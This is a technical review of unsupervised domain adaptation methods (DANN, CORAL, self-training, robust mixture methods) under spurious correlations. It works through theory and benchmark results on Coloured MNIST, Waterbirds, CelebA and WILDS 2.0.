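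Their most natural example uses a collection of 397,000 short biographies. The task is to tell two professions apart, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The link between gender and profession already exists in these data, but Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical one for the profession 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the labels. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, ERM had 43.4% accuracy and IRMv1 had 78.8%. IRMv1's advantage over ERM was larger for similar professions (44 points on average) than for dissimilar ones (27 points), mainly because ERM relied less on gender when the text made the profession obvious. For DJs and paralegals, ERM reached 74.9%, and IRMv1's lead of 6.6 points was smaller than its uncertainty.

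## Why can unlabelled target data mislead a model when the spurious attribute shifts?

Unlike the domain generalisation methods compared so far, unsupervised domain adaptation methods train on unlabelled images from the target domain. One might hope that a few thousand of these images would reveal that a shortcut no longer predicts the label.

On Coloured MNIST, unlabelled target images show that the relation between colour and shape has changed, but not why. If colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in a single source domain and 10% in the usual target, colour and shape point to the same label in 70% of source images but only 30% of target images. Either colour or shape could have a new relation to the label, and the usual adaptation methods have no way to tell which. They tend to keep whichever feature worked better in the source, which here is colour.

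The Coloured MNIST figures below are calculated from these agreement rates, assuming balanced labels and unlimited data. They show what the methods' objectives favour, but a real training run may not reach it.

### How alignment methods use target images

Distribution alignment and self-training, the two most common families of adaptation methods, both had mixed results when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on the realistic datasets of WILDS.

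One alignment method is domain-adversarial training (DANN), from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. In domain generalisation, DANN compares the source domains with each other, but its original purpose was to compare the source with the target. The network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. One training step goes as follows:

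1. Pass a labelled source image and an unlabelled target image through the feature extractor.
2. Predict the label of the source image from its features and compute the loss L_y. The target image has no label, so it plays no part here.
3. Let the domain classifier guess, for both images, whether they come from the source or the target, and compute its loss L_d.
4. Update the label predictor to lower L_y, and the domain classifier to lower L_d.
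5. Update the feature extractor to lower L_y and raise L_d:

*θ* ← *θ* − *μ* · (∂L_y/∂*θ* − *λ* · ∂L_d/∂*θ*)

*θ* are the parameters of the feature extractor, *μ* is the learning rate, and *λ* sets the weight given to alignment. The minus sign before *λ* is the same gradient reversal as in domain generalisation. Ganin and colleagues put it into a separate layer, so standard software can carry out all the updates together. After training, only the feature extractor and the label predictor are needed.

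Ganin and colleagues demonstrate DANN on two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. The target is the same figure rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network did not fully fit the rotated points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. The rotation moves the classes only a little, so the easiest way to align the source and target features is probably to match each class with itself.

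Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replace the domain classifier with a fixed measure of distance. Each step passes a batch of source images and a batch of target images through the same network and computes the covariance matrices of the resulting features, *C*_S and *C*_T. With *d* features, the distance is

ℓ_CORAL = ‖*C*_S − *C*_T‖² / (4*d*²)

Training then updates the network to lower the classification loss on the source batch plus *λ* · ℓ_CORAL. Sun and Saenko warn that minimising ℓ_CORAL alone could lead to useless features, because a network that maps every image to the same point makes ℓ_CORAL zero. They choose *λ* so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. This rule requires no target labels, but it doesn't show whether the aligned features are the right ones.

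### The term that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Ganin and colleagues derived DANN from a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) present in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let *H* be the set of classifiers from which a method can choose, and let ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) be the error rates of a classifier *h* on source and target. With unlimited data, every *h* in *H* satisfies

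ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + [ε_S(*h**) + ε_T(*h**)]

Here *h** is the classifier in *H* with the smallest sum of source and target errors. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence term ½ *d*(S, T) is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers in *H*. With finite data, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

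The proof has three steps:

1. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h** plus the share of target inputs on which *h* and *h** disagree.
2. That share is at most ½ *d*(S, T) larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. If two binary classifiers disagree about a source example, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h**) of the source.

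Labelled source data are enough to estimate the first term of the bound, and unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate the second, the divergence between source and target. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more errors the classifier makes, the smaller the estimated divergence. DANN trains a classifier of this kind alongside its label predictor.

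The third term, the joint error, contains the target error of *h**, so nobody can compute it without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues write that if the joint error is large, no classifier does well on both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. They consider a small joint error the most relevant case for adaptation. In a simpler version of the bound, the last term is the difference between the source and target labelling rules. They expect this difference to be small in practice, but Coloured MNIST was designed to make it large.

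### Alignment on Coloured MNIST

Alignment also changes the joint error, because discarding information from the features leaves fewer classifiers available. The table applies the bound to three sets of features that a network might keep. Each row uses the classifier with the lowest source error, and "visible sum" is the part of the bound that a method can estimate without target labels.

| Features kept | Source error | ½ divergence | Visible sum | Joint error | Actual target error |
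|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Colour only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Colour has zero divergence because red and green are equally common in source and target, and the same goes for the two classes of digit. Keeping both colour and shape makes the divergence nonzero, because the colour rule and the shape rule disagree on 30% of the source and 70% of the target. A method that minimises the visible sum of source error and divergence therefore keeps colour alone. This doubles the joint error, because the source and target errors of any colour-based classifier sum to 1.

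The full bound for colour is 1.1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For shape it is 0.75. The bound holds in every row, but a method cannot estimate the part of it that separates a good choice from a bad one.

DANN's objective also favours colour over shape. Neither feature on its own reveals the domain, and colour has the lower source loss, so colour gives the better objective at any *λ*. With the usual logarithmic loss, keeping shape as well as colour would lower the source loss by about 0.05 but also lower the domain classifier's loss by about 0.16, so colour alone gives a better objective than both features once *λ* exceeds roughly 0.3. CORAL favours colour for the same reason. If both features are coded as ±1, their covariance is 0.4 in the source and −0.4 in the target, so CORAL's penalty is 0.08 when both are kept and zero when only one is.

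ERM trained on this source also predicts from colour whenever colour and shape conflict, and it has the same 90% error on the target, so alignment did not create that error. But ERM may leave shape information in the network's features, where a retrained last layer could use it, whereas successful alignment removes it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that shows the problem more directly. It replaces the joint error with the average gap between the label probabilities that source and target assign to the same features. A red image has a 90% chance of label 1 in the source and 10% in the target, so the gap for colour is 0.8. The bound for colour is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals the target error. For shape the gap is 0, and the bound of 0.25 also equals the target error. Both bounds are tighter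 than the 1.1 and 0.75 obtained with the joint error, but the gap also cannot be measured without target labels.

Zhao and colleagues also construct a case where a perfect classifier exists before alignment but not after. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. Before alignment, a classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain.

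Suppose the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the alignment is perfect. But label 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so zero source error means 100% target error.

If the network instead replaces each target input *x* with 2 − *x*, the distributions match equally well and the labels match too, but nothing in the unlabelled data favours either transformation. The two domains share no inputs in this example, so the failure does not require any input's label to change.

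### Self-training on confident mistakes

Self-training makes no attempt to match distributions. It assigns labels to the target images and trains on them. A typical version has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to predict labels for the target images. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Keep only the pseudo-labels to which the classifier gives a high probability, say above 90%.
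4. Retrain on the source labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together, and return to step 2.

Pseudo-labelling adapts a model to the target domain by training it on its own confident predictions there, on the assumption that most of them are correct. On Coloured MNIST, a classifier trained on the source domain relies on colour, so its pseudo-labels are correct for only 10% of the target images.

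The confidence threshold improves this less than one might expect. When colour and shape point to the same label, the source classifier gives that label a probability of 96%. When they conflict, it follows colour with a probability of 75%. A threshold of 90% therefore keeps only the images on which colour and shape agree, which make up 30% of the target. Only 25% of the pseudo-labels on those images are correct, although the classifier's estimate is 96%. The threshold works only if the classifier's confidence, which is accurate on the source, is also accurate on the target.

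Retraining can then entrench the mistake. Without a threshold, and with equal numbers of source and target images, colour matches the training label in 95% of the combined data, because it matches every pseudo-label, while shape matches in only 52.5%. In the source data alone, the figures were 90% and 75%, so the first round of self-training has removed nearly all the evidence in favour of shape. With the threshold, colour matches in 92% and shape in 81%, which is less harmful but still favours colour.

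A starting classifier that followed shape would have produced pseudo-labels that are right 75% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting classifier. Kim and colleagues name two common situations in which alignment and pseudo-labelling work poorly. One is spurious correlations in the source, and the other is a shortage of unlabelled target data, which makes estimates of the target distribution unreliable and pseudo-labels noisy. More target images would help with the shortage but not with the spurious correlation, since all the calculations above already assume an unlimited supply.

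### Two targets with the same images

Even a cleverer method could not tell from these data alone that colour is the feature that changed. The usual target, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time and shape 75%, contains the same four kinds of images in the same proportions as another target where colour agrees 90% of the time and shape 25%.

| Image | Share of either target | Probability of label 1 if colour has reversed | Probability of label 1 if shape has reversed |
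|---|---|---|---|
| Red, digit 5 to 9 | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Red, digit 0 to 4 | 35% | 4% | 96% |
| Green, digit 5 to 9 | 35% | 96% | 4% |
| Green, digit 0 to 4 | 15% | 75% | 25% |

The second target has the same images as the first, but with every label flipped. A method given source labels and target images therefore has the same information in both cases and produces the same classifier. Each prediction is right in one target and wrong in the other, so the classifier's two accuracies sum to 100%. For example, a colour rule scores 10% on the first target and 90% on the second, while a shape rule scores 75% and 25%. No method can guarantee more than 50% on both, even by randomising its predictions.

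The joint error for colour is therefore 1.0 in the first target and 0.2 in the second, while for shape it is 0.5 and 1.0. Each target shares a reasonable classifier with the source (shape in the first, colour in the second), but knowing that such a classifier exists does not help to find it.

Choosing between the two targets requires an assumption about which feature is stable. The second target may look absurd because people know that the digits matter in MNIST, but that knowledge is not in the data. Suppose instead that the label records whether a machine is faulty, the colour comes from its warning lamp, and the digit is a code for the factory's work shift. If a new rota has changed which shifts get the troublesome machines, the second target is the natural one, and a method that followed the digit would be wrong.

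*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves more general results of this kind. It considers three assumptions: that the unlabelled inputs of source and target are similar, that some available classifier has low error on both, and that the probability of a label given an input is the same in both. If either of the first two is missing, no method without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even when the other two assumptions hold.

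They also show that a popular method, reweighting the source examples to match the target's inputs, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the two tasks provide the same training data. Matching either of the two targets above, for example, means weighting images on which colour and shape conflict by 2.3 and the others by 0.43. In the reweighted source, colour predicts the label correctly 81% of the time and shape only 46%, so colour's lead grows from 15 points to 35. This helps the model if shape's correlation with the label has reversed in the target, but misleads it if colour's has.

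Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which then provably help. The argument from two identical-looking targets does not rule this out, because it shows only that unlabelled data are insufficient on their own.

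### What a second labelled source adds

A second labelled source in which colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples would provide some evidence that the relation between colour and label can change, but no evidence that the relation between shape and label does.

In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a feature conditionally invariant if its distribution within each class is the same in all the sources and the target. Shape meets this definition in the usual target. Colour is what they call a label-flipping feature, because its correlation with the label has opposite signs in source and target. With the features coded as ±1, that correlation is 0.8 in the first source and −0.8 in the target.

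They start with class-conditional alignment of the labelled sources, which needs no target data. They argue that features that are invariant across varied sources will probably be invariant in the target too. This is a plausible assumption, but it doesn't follow from the data. The second source does not rule out the target in which the relationship between shape and label has reversed. A spurious feature that happened to be equally predictive in both sources would also look stable.

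Once someone accepts the assumption, the unlabelled target images become informative. Suppose that a shape-based classifier really does have an error of 25% on the target. Colour and shape disagree on 70% of the target images, which anyone can check without labels. When they disagree, one of them is wrong, and shape is wrong on at most 25% of the images. A colour-based classifier must therefore be wrong on at least 70% − 25% = 45%. Wu and colleagues use conditionally invariant features in this spirit to detect when another adaptation method has failed. (If the assumption is false and shape has reversed, the same reasoning condemns a colour-based classifier that is right 90% of the time.)

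They also propose a modified alignment method, JointDIP, which requires source and target features to match jointly with the conditionally invariant ones. Colour alone passes an ordinary alignment test, but colour together with shape fails because the combinations occur in different proportions in source and target. The invariant features therefore make the change in colour detectable. However, methods that rely only on features that are stable across all sources may discard useful ones. In the usual target, for example, a classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time, while one that used colour in reverse would be right 90% of the time.

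Kim and colleagues instead assume that the target's label probabilities are a mixture of those estimated from several sources. In the two sources above, an image on which both clues point to label 1 has that label with a probability of 96% or 92%. Any mixture of these lies between 92% and 96%, far above the target's 25%. The assumption suits a target that recombines the source populations, but these two sources are too similar for it to cover a full reversal.

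### When the label frequencies differ

Even without a shortcut, alignment discourages a feature that identifies tumours perfectly if tumours are more common in one hospital than in the other. Suppose half of the tissue patches from the source hospital show a tumour, but only 10% of those from the target hospital do. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses only these features must predict "tumour" equally often in both, so it must make errors in at least one.

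A classifier that predicts a tumour for half of the patches in each domain can be perfect on the source, but it will wrongly label at least 40% of all target patches as tumours. Predicting tumours less often in both domains can reduce errors on the target, but it adds errors on the source, and the two error rates still sum to at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound for two classes:

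ε_S(*h*) + ε_T(*h*) ≥ ½ · (*D*_labels − *D*_features)²

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *D*_labels compares the label frequencies of source and target, and *D*_features compares their feature distributions. The bound applies when *D*_labels is at least as large as *D*_features, even if source and target have separate feature extractors.

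In the hospital example, *D*_labels is about 0.38. With perfect alignment *D*_features is zero, so the errors must sum to at least ½ × 0.38² ≈ 7%. This bound is much weaker than the 40% from the direct count, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest. When they trained DANN on pairs of digit collections with different label frequencies, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then declined while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the bound, but the collections also differ in other ways.

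The bound does not explain the failure on Coloured MNIST. The two labels are equally common in source and target there, so the bound only requires the errors to sum to at least zero. The same is true of the number-line example.

One way to handle the problem of label frequencies is relaxed alignment, which allows the source and target feature distributions to differ as long as no feature value is more than 1 + *β* times as common in the target as in the source. The perfect tumour feature satisfies this with *β* = 0.8, because the share of patches without a tumour rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. On Coloured MNIST, a *β* of about 1.33 or more would allow a model to keep both colour and shape, but colour would still predict the source labels better than shape does.

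*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes the lower bound to mean that learning invariant features while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. It proposes an alternative condition, generalised label shift, which requires the features to have the same distribution only within each class and allows class frequencies to change. In the hospital example, giving source patches with a tumour a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1.8 would reproduce the target's class frequencies. The perfect tumour feature would then have exactly the same distribution in the weighted source data and the target data.

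On Coloured MNIST, shape satisfies this condition and colour does not, but checking the condition directly requires target labels. Wu and colleagues remark that nobody knows how to use the algorithms proposed for generalised label shift to identify such features reliably.

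## What happened when adaptation methods were run on these benchmarks?

According to the calculations above, alignment and self-training should leave a network relying on colour in Coloured MNIST, but a real network may not follow its objective that closely. Kim and colleagues tested this fairly directly by running nine established adaptation methods on Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. WILDS 2.0, a much larger comparison from 2021, covers eight realistic datasets, but only one was designed around a known spurious attribute.

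### Three groups as the source, the fourth as the target

Kim and colleagues used three of each dataset's four groups as the labelled source and the remaining group, a rare one, as the target. The methods received the target's training images without labels. In Waterbirds, the source has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. The target has 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA it has 1,387 blond men, and in Coloured MNIST it has 2,998 images with one combination of label and colour.

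The table gives percentage accuracy on separate test images from the target group. MCD trains two classifiers on shared features, finds target images on which they disagree, and changes the features until they agree. Kim and colleagues developed the robust method.

| Method | Target data in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | unlabelled | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
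| CORAL | unlabelled | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| MCD | unlabelled | 59.0 | 30.7 | 1.9 |
| GroupDRO | none | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Robust method | unlabelled | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| GroupDRO | labelled | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

On CelebA, all nine established adaptation methods did worse than ERM, which used no target data. On Waterbirds, four did better than ERM and five did worse. None of the nine exceeded 4.4% on Coloured MNIST.

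Most of the same methods work well on an ordinary change of domain. A second experiment used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and USPS (handwritten digits from envelopes) as the domains. The methods had either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images of each digit, and the table gives both accuracies in that order.

| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no target images) | 59.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
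| DANN | 66.0 / 61.2 | 82.0 / 74.3 | 74.8 / 51.1 |
| CORAL | 75.4 / 63.6 | 90.4 / 85.4 | 75.9 / 64.7 |
| MCD | 79.1 / 61.3 | 89.3 / 84.5 | 96.1 / 85.9 |
| Robust method | 92.0 / 87.0 | 92.1 / 87.1 | 90.3 / 86.4 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results to both spurious correlations and a shortage of target images. The shortage can't be the main reason on CelebA or Coloured MNIST, because both supply more target images than the 1,000 in the larger digit experiment. Even with 100 images in total, CORAL and MCD beat ERM on all three pairs of digit collections.

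### The set of plausible targets

The robust method does not try to make source and target look alike. It defines a set of plausible targets and trains a classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

1. Train a network on the whole source and keep its features *z*(*x*).
2. Draw ten random samples from the source, each a fifth of its size.
3. Fit a simple classifier to the features of each sample *k*. Its output *p*_k(*y*|*x*) is one estimate of the label probabilities.
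4. Count a target as plausible if its label probabilities are a weighted average of the ten estimates and its inputs lie close to the observed target images in feature space.
5. Train the final classifier *f* to minimise the highest loss over this set.

With *x*_i for the unlabelled target images and *β*_k for the weights, the last step is approximately

min over *f*, max over *β*, of Σ_i max_{‖*z*′ − *z*(*x*_i)‖ ≤ *ε*₁} ℓ( *f*(*z*′), Σ_k *β*_k *p*_k(·|*x*_i) )

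where the weights may differ from equal weights by at most *ε*₂. Training alternates between moving the features of each target image so that the loss rises, giving more weight to the estimates that the classifier fits worst, and updating the classifier to lower the loss. If *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are both zero, what remains is self-training with the average of ten pseudo-labels. A larger *ε*₁ protects against having seen too few target images, and a larger *ε*₂ against trusting the wrong estimate.

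The method draws random samples because the source may mix subpopulations, in which case some samples will contain more of one than others. In Waterbirds, each sample has about 950 images, of which an average of 37 show landbirds on water. That number varies by about six between samples, so the ten estimates may differ somewhat in how much they rely on the background. However, no sample contains a waterbird on land.

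### A target with only one class

A serious weakness of the experiment is that every target image has the same label. A model that always predicted "waterbird" would score 100% on the Waterbirds target, more than GroupDRO with labelled target data, but only 22% on the source.

Kim and colleagues report accuracy on the target group but not on the other three, so their 87.3% doesn't show whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of bird on land or just predicts "waterbird" more often. The second possibility is a concern because, once the features are fixed, the objective sums losses over target images only and has no term for mistakes on the labelled source. If most of the pseudo-labels for the 56 target images favour "waterbird", the classifier can lower its loss by favouring that label for every image.

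Reporting average accuracy alongside group accuracy would have shown whether the robust method's 39-point gain over ERM on Waterbirds came at the expense of landbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports both for ERM trained on all four groups: 62.6% worst-group and 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds, and 47.7% and 94.9% on CelebA.

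Having only one class in the target also puts alignment methods at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with backgrounds. As with the two hospitals that had different tumour rates, perfect alignment would force a classifier to predict "waterbird" equally often in source and target. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "waterbird" for 22% of images, so it can classify at most 22% of the target correctly. Every further point of target accuracy lowers source accuracy by at least one point. For CelebA the corresponding limit is about 14%, the share of blond women among the source images. DANN's target accuracies of 35.8% and 23.5% are a little above these limits, as one would expect from imperfect alignment. They would be unsurprising even if DANN had ignored the background and the person's gender entirely.

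Kim and colleagues argue that alignment failed because it matched the spurious attribute. They may well be right, but the results do not establish this, because the experiment changes the attribute and the label frequencies together. The digit experiment, where the target contains all ten digits in equal numbers, also changes both.

GroupDRO's result on CelebA suggests that label frequency matters a lot. When the training data contained no blond men, GroupDRO beat ERM by 27.5 points. The only blond people in that data were women, and they were rare, so GroupDRO probably gave them extra weight and made the model predict "blond" more often for everyone. The baselines don't include ERM trained on equal numbers of examples per class, which would have been a useful comparison.

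Kim and colleagues also misstate the size of the CelebA target test set, giving 642 images for both Waterbirds and CelebA. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists only 1,749 blond men in CelebA. The training set contains 1,387 of them, which leaves at most 362 for validation and testing, so the true test set must be smaller than 642. The figure was presumably copied from Waterbirds.

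### Tuning with target labels

The main results also depend on a few target labels. Kim and colleagues chose *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ from 30 combinations by accuracy on a labelled validation set from the target, with ten examples per class. If the target has only one class, a model that always predicts that class also scores perfectly on such a set.

They also tuned the competing methods with target labels, so the comparison does not obviously favour their own. But this means the results don't measure what someone could achieve with unlabelled target data alone. When they chose the robust method's settings by leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs no target labels, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.0% to 76.0% on CelebA and from 7.5% to 4.9% on Coloured MNIST. It was still more accurate than all nine established methods, even though those were tuned with target labels.

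The problem is common in research on adaptation. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that approximate physical simulations, describes model selection as crucial and often overlooked. It recommends evaluating each adaptation method together with a procedure for choosing models without target labels.

### Why Coloured MNIST defeated every method

The robust method reached 87.3% on Waterbirds but only 7.5% on Coloured MNIST. How the two sources were built can explain much of this gap.

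Kim and colleagues say their Coloured MNIST uses the digits 0 and 1, but their source, target and test sets total 37,966 images, and MNIST has only about 14,000 images of those two digits. They probably mean the usual task of telling low digits from high ones, with 25% label noise. GroupDRO's 73.1% with labelled target data fits this reading, since it is close to the 75% that shape alone gives.

In their version, green usually goes with label 1, and the target consists of green images with label 0. The source excludes that group, so all its green images have label 1. About a quarter of them show a low digit because of the flipped labels. Posterior drift is therefore at its most extreme for green low digits, which all have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target.

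The best classifier for this source predicts 1 for every green image, which gives 0% accuracy on the target. ERM gets 0.9%. The rule causes no errors in any of the three source groups, so GroupDRO doesn't penalise it. The robust method also keeps the rule, because every green image in all ten samples has label 1. Every weighted average of the ten estimates therefore favours label 1 for green, and the real target lies outside the set of plausible targets.

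In Waterbirds, the source contains no waterbirds on land, and the target contains nothing else. A rule that uses only the bird labels every source image correctly, but so does a rule that predicts "waterbird" only when both the bird and the background indicate it. On the target, the first rule would always be right and the second always wrong. ERM's accuracy of 48.4% is about halfway between them, so an adaptation method could improve on it without contradicting any source label.

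### WILDS 2.0

Sagawa, Koh and their co-authors tested adaptation on more realistic data five years earlier. For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and left the labelled training and test sets as they were. They compared ERM with three kinds of methods:

- **Alignment:** CORAL and DANN.
- **Self-training:** Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student. Pseudo-Label updates its labels with every batch. FixMatch does the same, but it labels a slightly altered image and then trains on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student first trains a complete "teacher" model, lets it label the images, and then trains a "student" on altered copies.
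- **Pre-training on the unlabelled data:** SwAV for images, which learns to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster, and masked language modelling for text, which learns to fill in hidden words. Ordinary training on the labelled source follows.

For each method and dataset, they tried ten random combinations of settings and chose the best on labelled data from separate validation domains, such as a hospital in neither the source nor the target. This is stricter than tuning on the target. They did not tune the pre-training. ERM had the same image augmentation as the other methods and about half their computing time.

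The table shows performance on the target domain. The metric is accuracy for Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat, worst-region accuracy for FMoW, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile for Amazon. PovertyMap is scored by correlation, OGB-MolPCBA by average precision, and iWildCam by F1 averaged over species. Higher is better for every metric, and a dash marks a combination the comparison did not include.

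| Dataset and what changes | Unlabelled data from | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: hospital | target | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: year and region | target | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap: country | target | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
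| GlobalWheat: place and time | target | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA: type of molecule | target | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Amazon: reviewer | target | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |
| iWildCam: camera location | other domains | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| CivilComments: identity mentioned | other comments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |

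The six datasets with unlabelled target data give 27 comparisons between an adaptation method and ERM. Adaptation beat ERM in four of them, all using Noisy Student or SwAV on Camelyon17 or FMoW. Neither CORAL nor DANN beat ERM on any of the six datasets.

On Camelyon17, SwAV's lead of 9.4 points is the largest in the table. Pre-training on target images can help here because the model learns what the new hospital's slides look like. Noisy Student's lead of 4.7 points is less certain, because ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across training runs. Augmentation made as much difference as any use of unlabelled data. It raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because it included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining.

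In FMoW, models classify the use of land or buildings in satellite images taken after the training period. Noisy Student raised ERM's accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM with the true labels of the "unlabelled" target images, it reached 58.7%. The images evidently contained much more useful information than the adaptation methods extracted without labels.

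FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on pseudo-labels and altered images, but FixMatch was 11 points worse than ERM on Camelyon17. FixMatch uses pseudo-labels from a model that is still poor, whereas Noisy Student takes them from a fully trained teacher. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this difference in timing explains the gap, though they did not test it separately.

The iWildCam task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The unlabelled images come from 3,215 extra cameras, not from the target cameras, so the methods could learn about variation between cameras but could not adapt to the target. None of the methods improved on ERM. Training with true labels for most of these extra images raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, so the images do contain information that can improve a model.

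### The one WILDS result about a spurious attribute

Most of these shifts mainly introduce new kinds of input, from new hospitals, countries or wheat fields, rather than change a spurious correlation. In Camelyon17, hospital and label are hardly related, although Mussard and colleagues describe the staining as a natural spurious correlation. In iWildCam, a model could use a camera's fixed background as a shortcut for predicting the animals that often pass it, but the benchmark does not measure this separately.

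CivilComments is the dataset in WILDS 2.0 with a clear spurious attribute, the mention of an identity. Its 1,551,515 unlabelled comments have no identity annotations, and Sagawa and colleagues treat them as coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones. They did not run the alignment methods CORAL and DANN on it because there was no difference between the two sets to remove. WILDS 2.0 therefore does not test alignment on any dataset with a known spurious attribute.

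The CivilComments experiment tests whether more data of the same kind reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut. Pseudo-labels raised worst-group accuracy from 66.6% to 66.9%, a negligible gain given a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs. ERM reached 69.4% when trained with the true toxicity labels for all the extra comments, so even flawless pseudo-labels would have added only about three points.

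That is a small gain from 1.5 million labels. The extra comments presumably have the same association between identity and toxicity as the original ones, so they give a model more evidence for the shortcut as well as for the core features. Idrissi and colleagues reached 72.0% on the same benchmark by reweighting groups in the labelled data alone. The comparison is rough because their models and settings differed, but it suggests that group balance matters more here than the amount of data.

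### A check on photographs and sketches

Faulty implementations could also produce results this poor. To check, Sagawa and colleagues ran the image methods on DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark of everyday objects, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. ERM was 35.9% accurate. FixMatch reached 50.2%, Noisy Student 39.7%, DANN 39.4%, SwAV 38.2% and Pseudo-Label 36.1%. Only CORAL, at 33.6%, did worse.

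Five of the six methods worked on the kind of task researchers usually test them on, and FixMatch, which did badly on Camelyon17, was the best by far. Success on one kind of shift is evidently a poor predictor of success on another, even when neither involves a spurious attribute.

But part of the difference may come from tuning. For DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings using the labels of the target training images, which they acknowledge overestimates performance in real use. For the WILDS datasets, they chose settings using other domains. They did not run DomainNet under this stricter rule, so the DomainNet check is good evidence that the code works but weaker evidence that the shifts alone explain the contrast.

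### Newer comparisons

Benchmarks for adaptation have since become more precise, though not necessarily more informative about shortcuts. Mussard and colleagues combined 20 classes with 20 visual styles in each of 12 image collections, using software that redraws an image in another style. This gives 4,800 groups. For adaptation, they chose five of the collections, with 25 combinations of source and target for each. When source and target have the same classes, the standard error of the average results is 73% smaller than in existing adaptation benchmarks.

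A method's better score on this benchmark is therefore less likely to come from a lucky choice of domains. But the adaptation tests use styles as domains, as PACS does, and the tests where style correlates with class belong to a separate benchmark for group fairness. Someone could use the same images to test adaptation methods from a source where style predicts the class to a target where it doesn't.

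*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) studies methods that keep adjusting a trained model to unlabelled test images as they arrive. Several versions of the model are adapted in parallel, and the best way of keeping them different from each other used their gradients. The experiments include Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and datasets with changes in style. The comparison uses average rather than worst-group accuracy.

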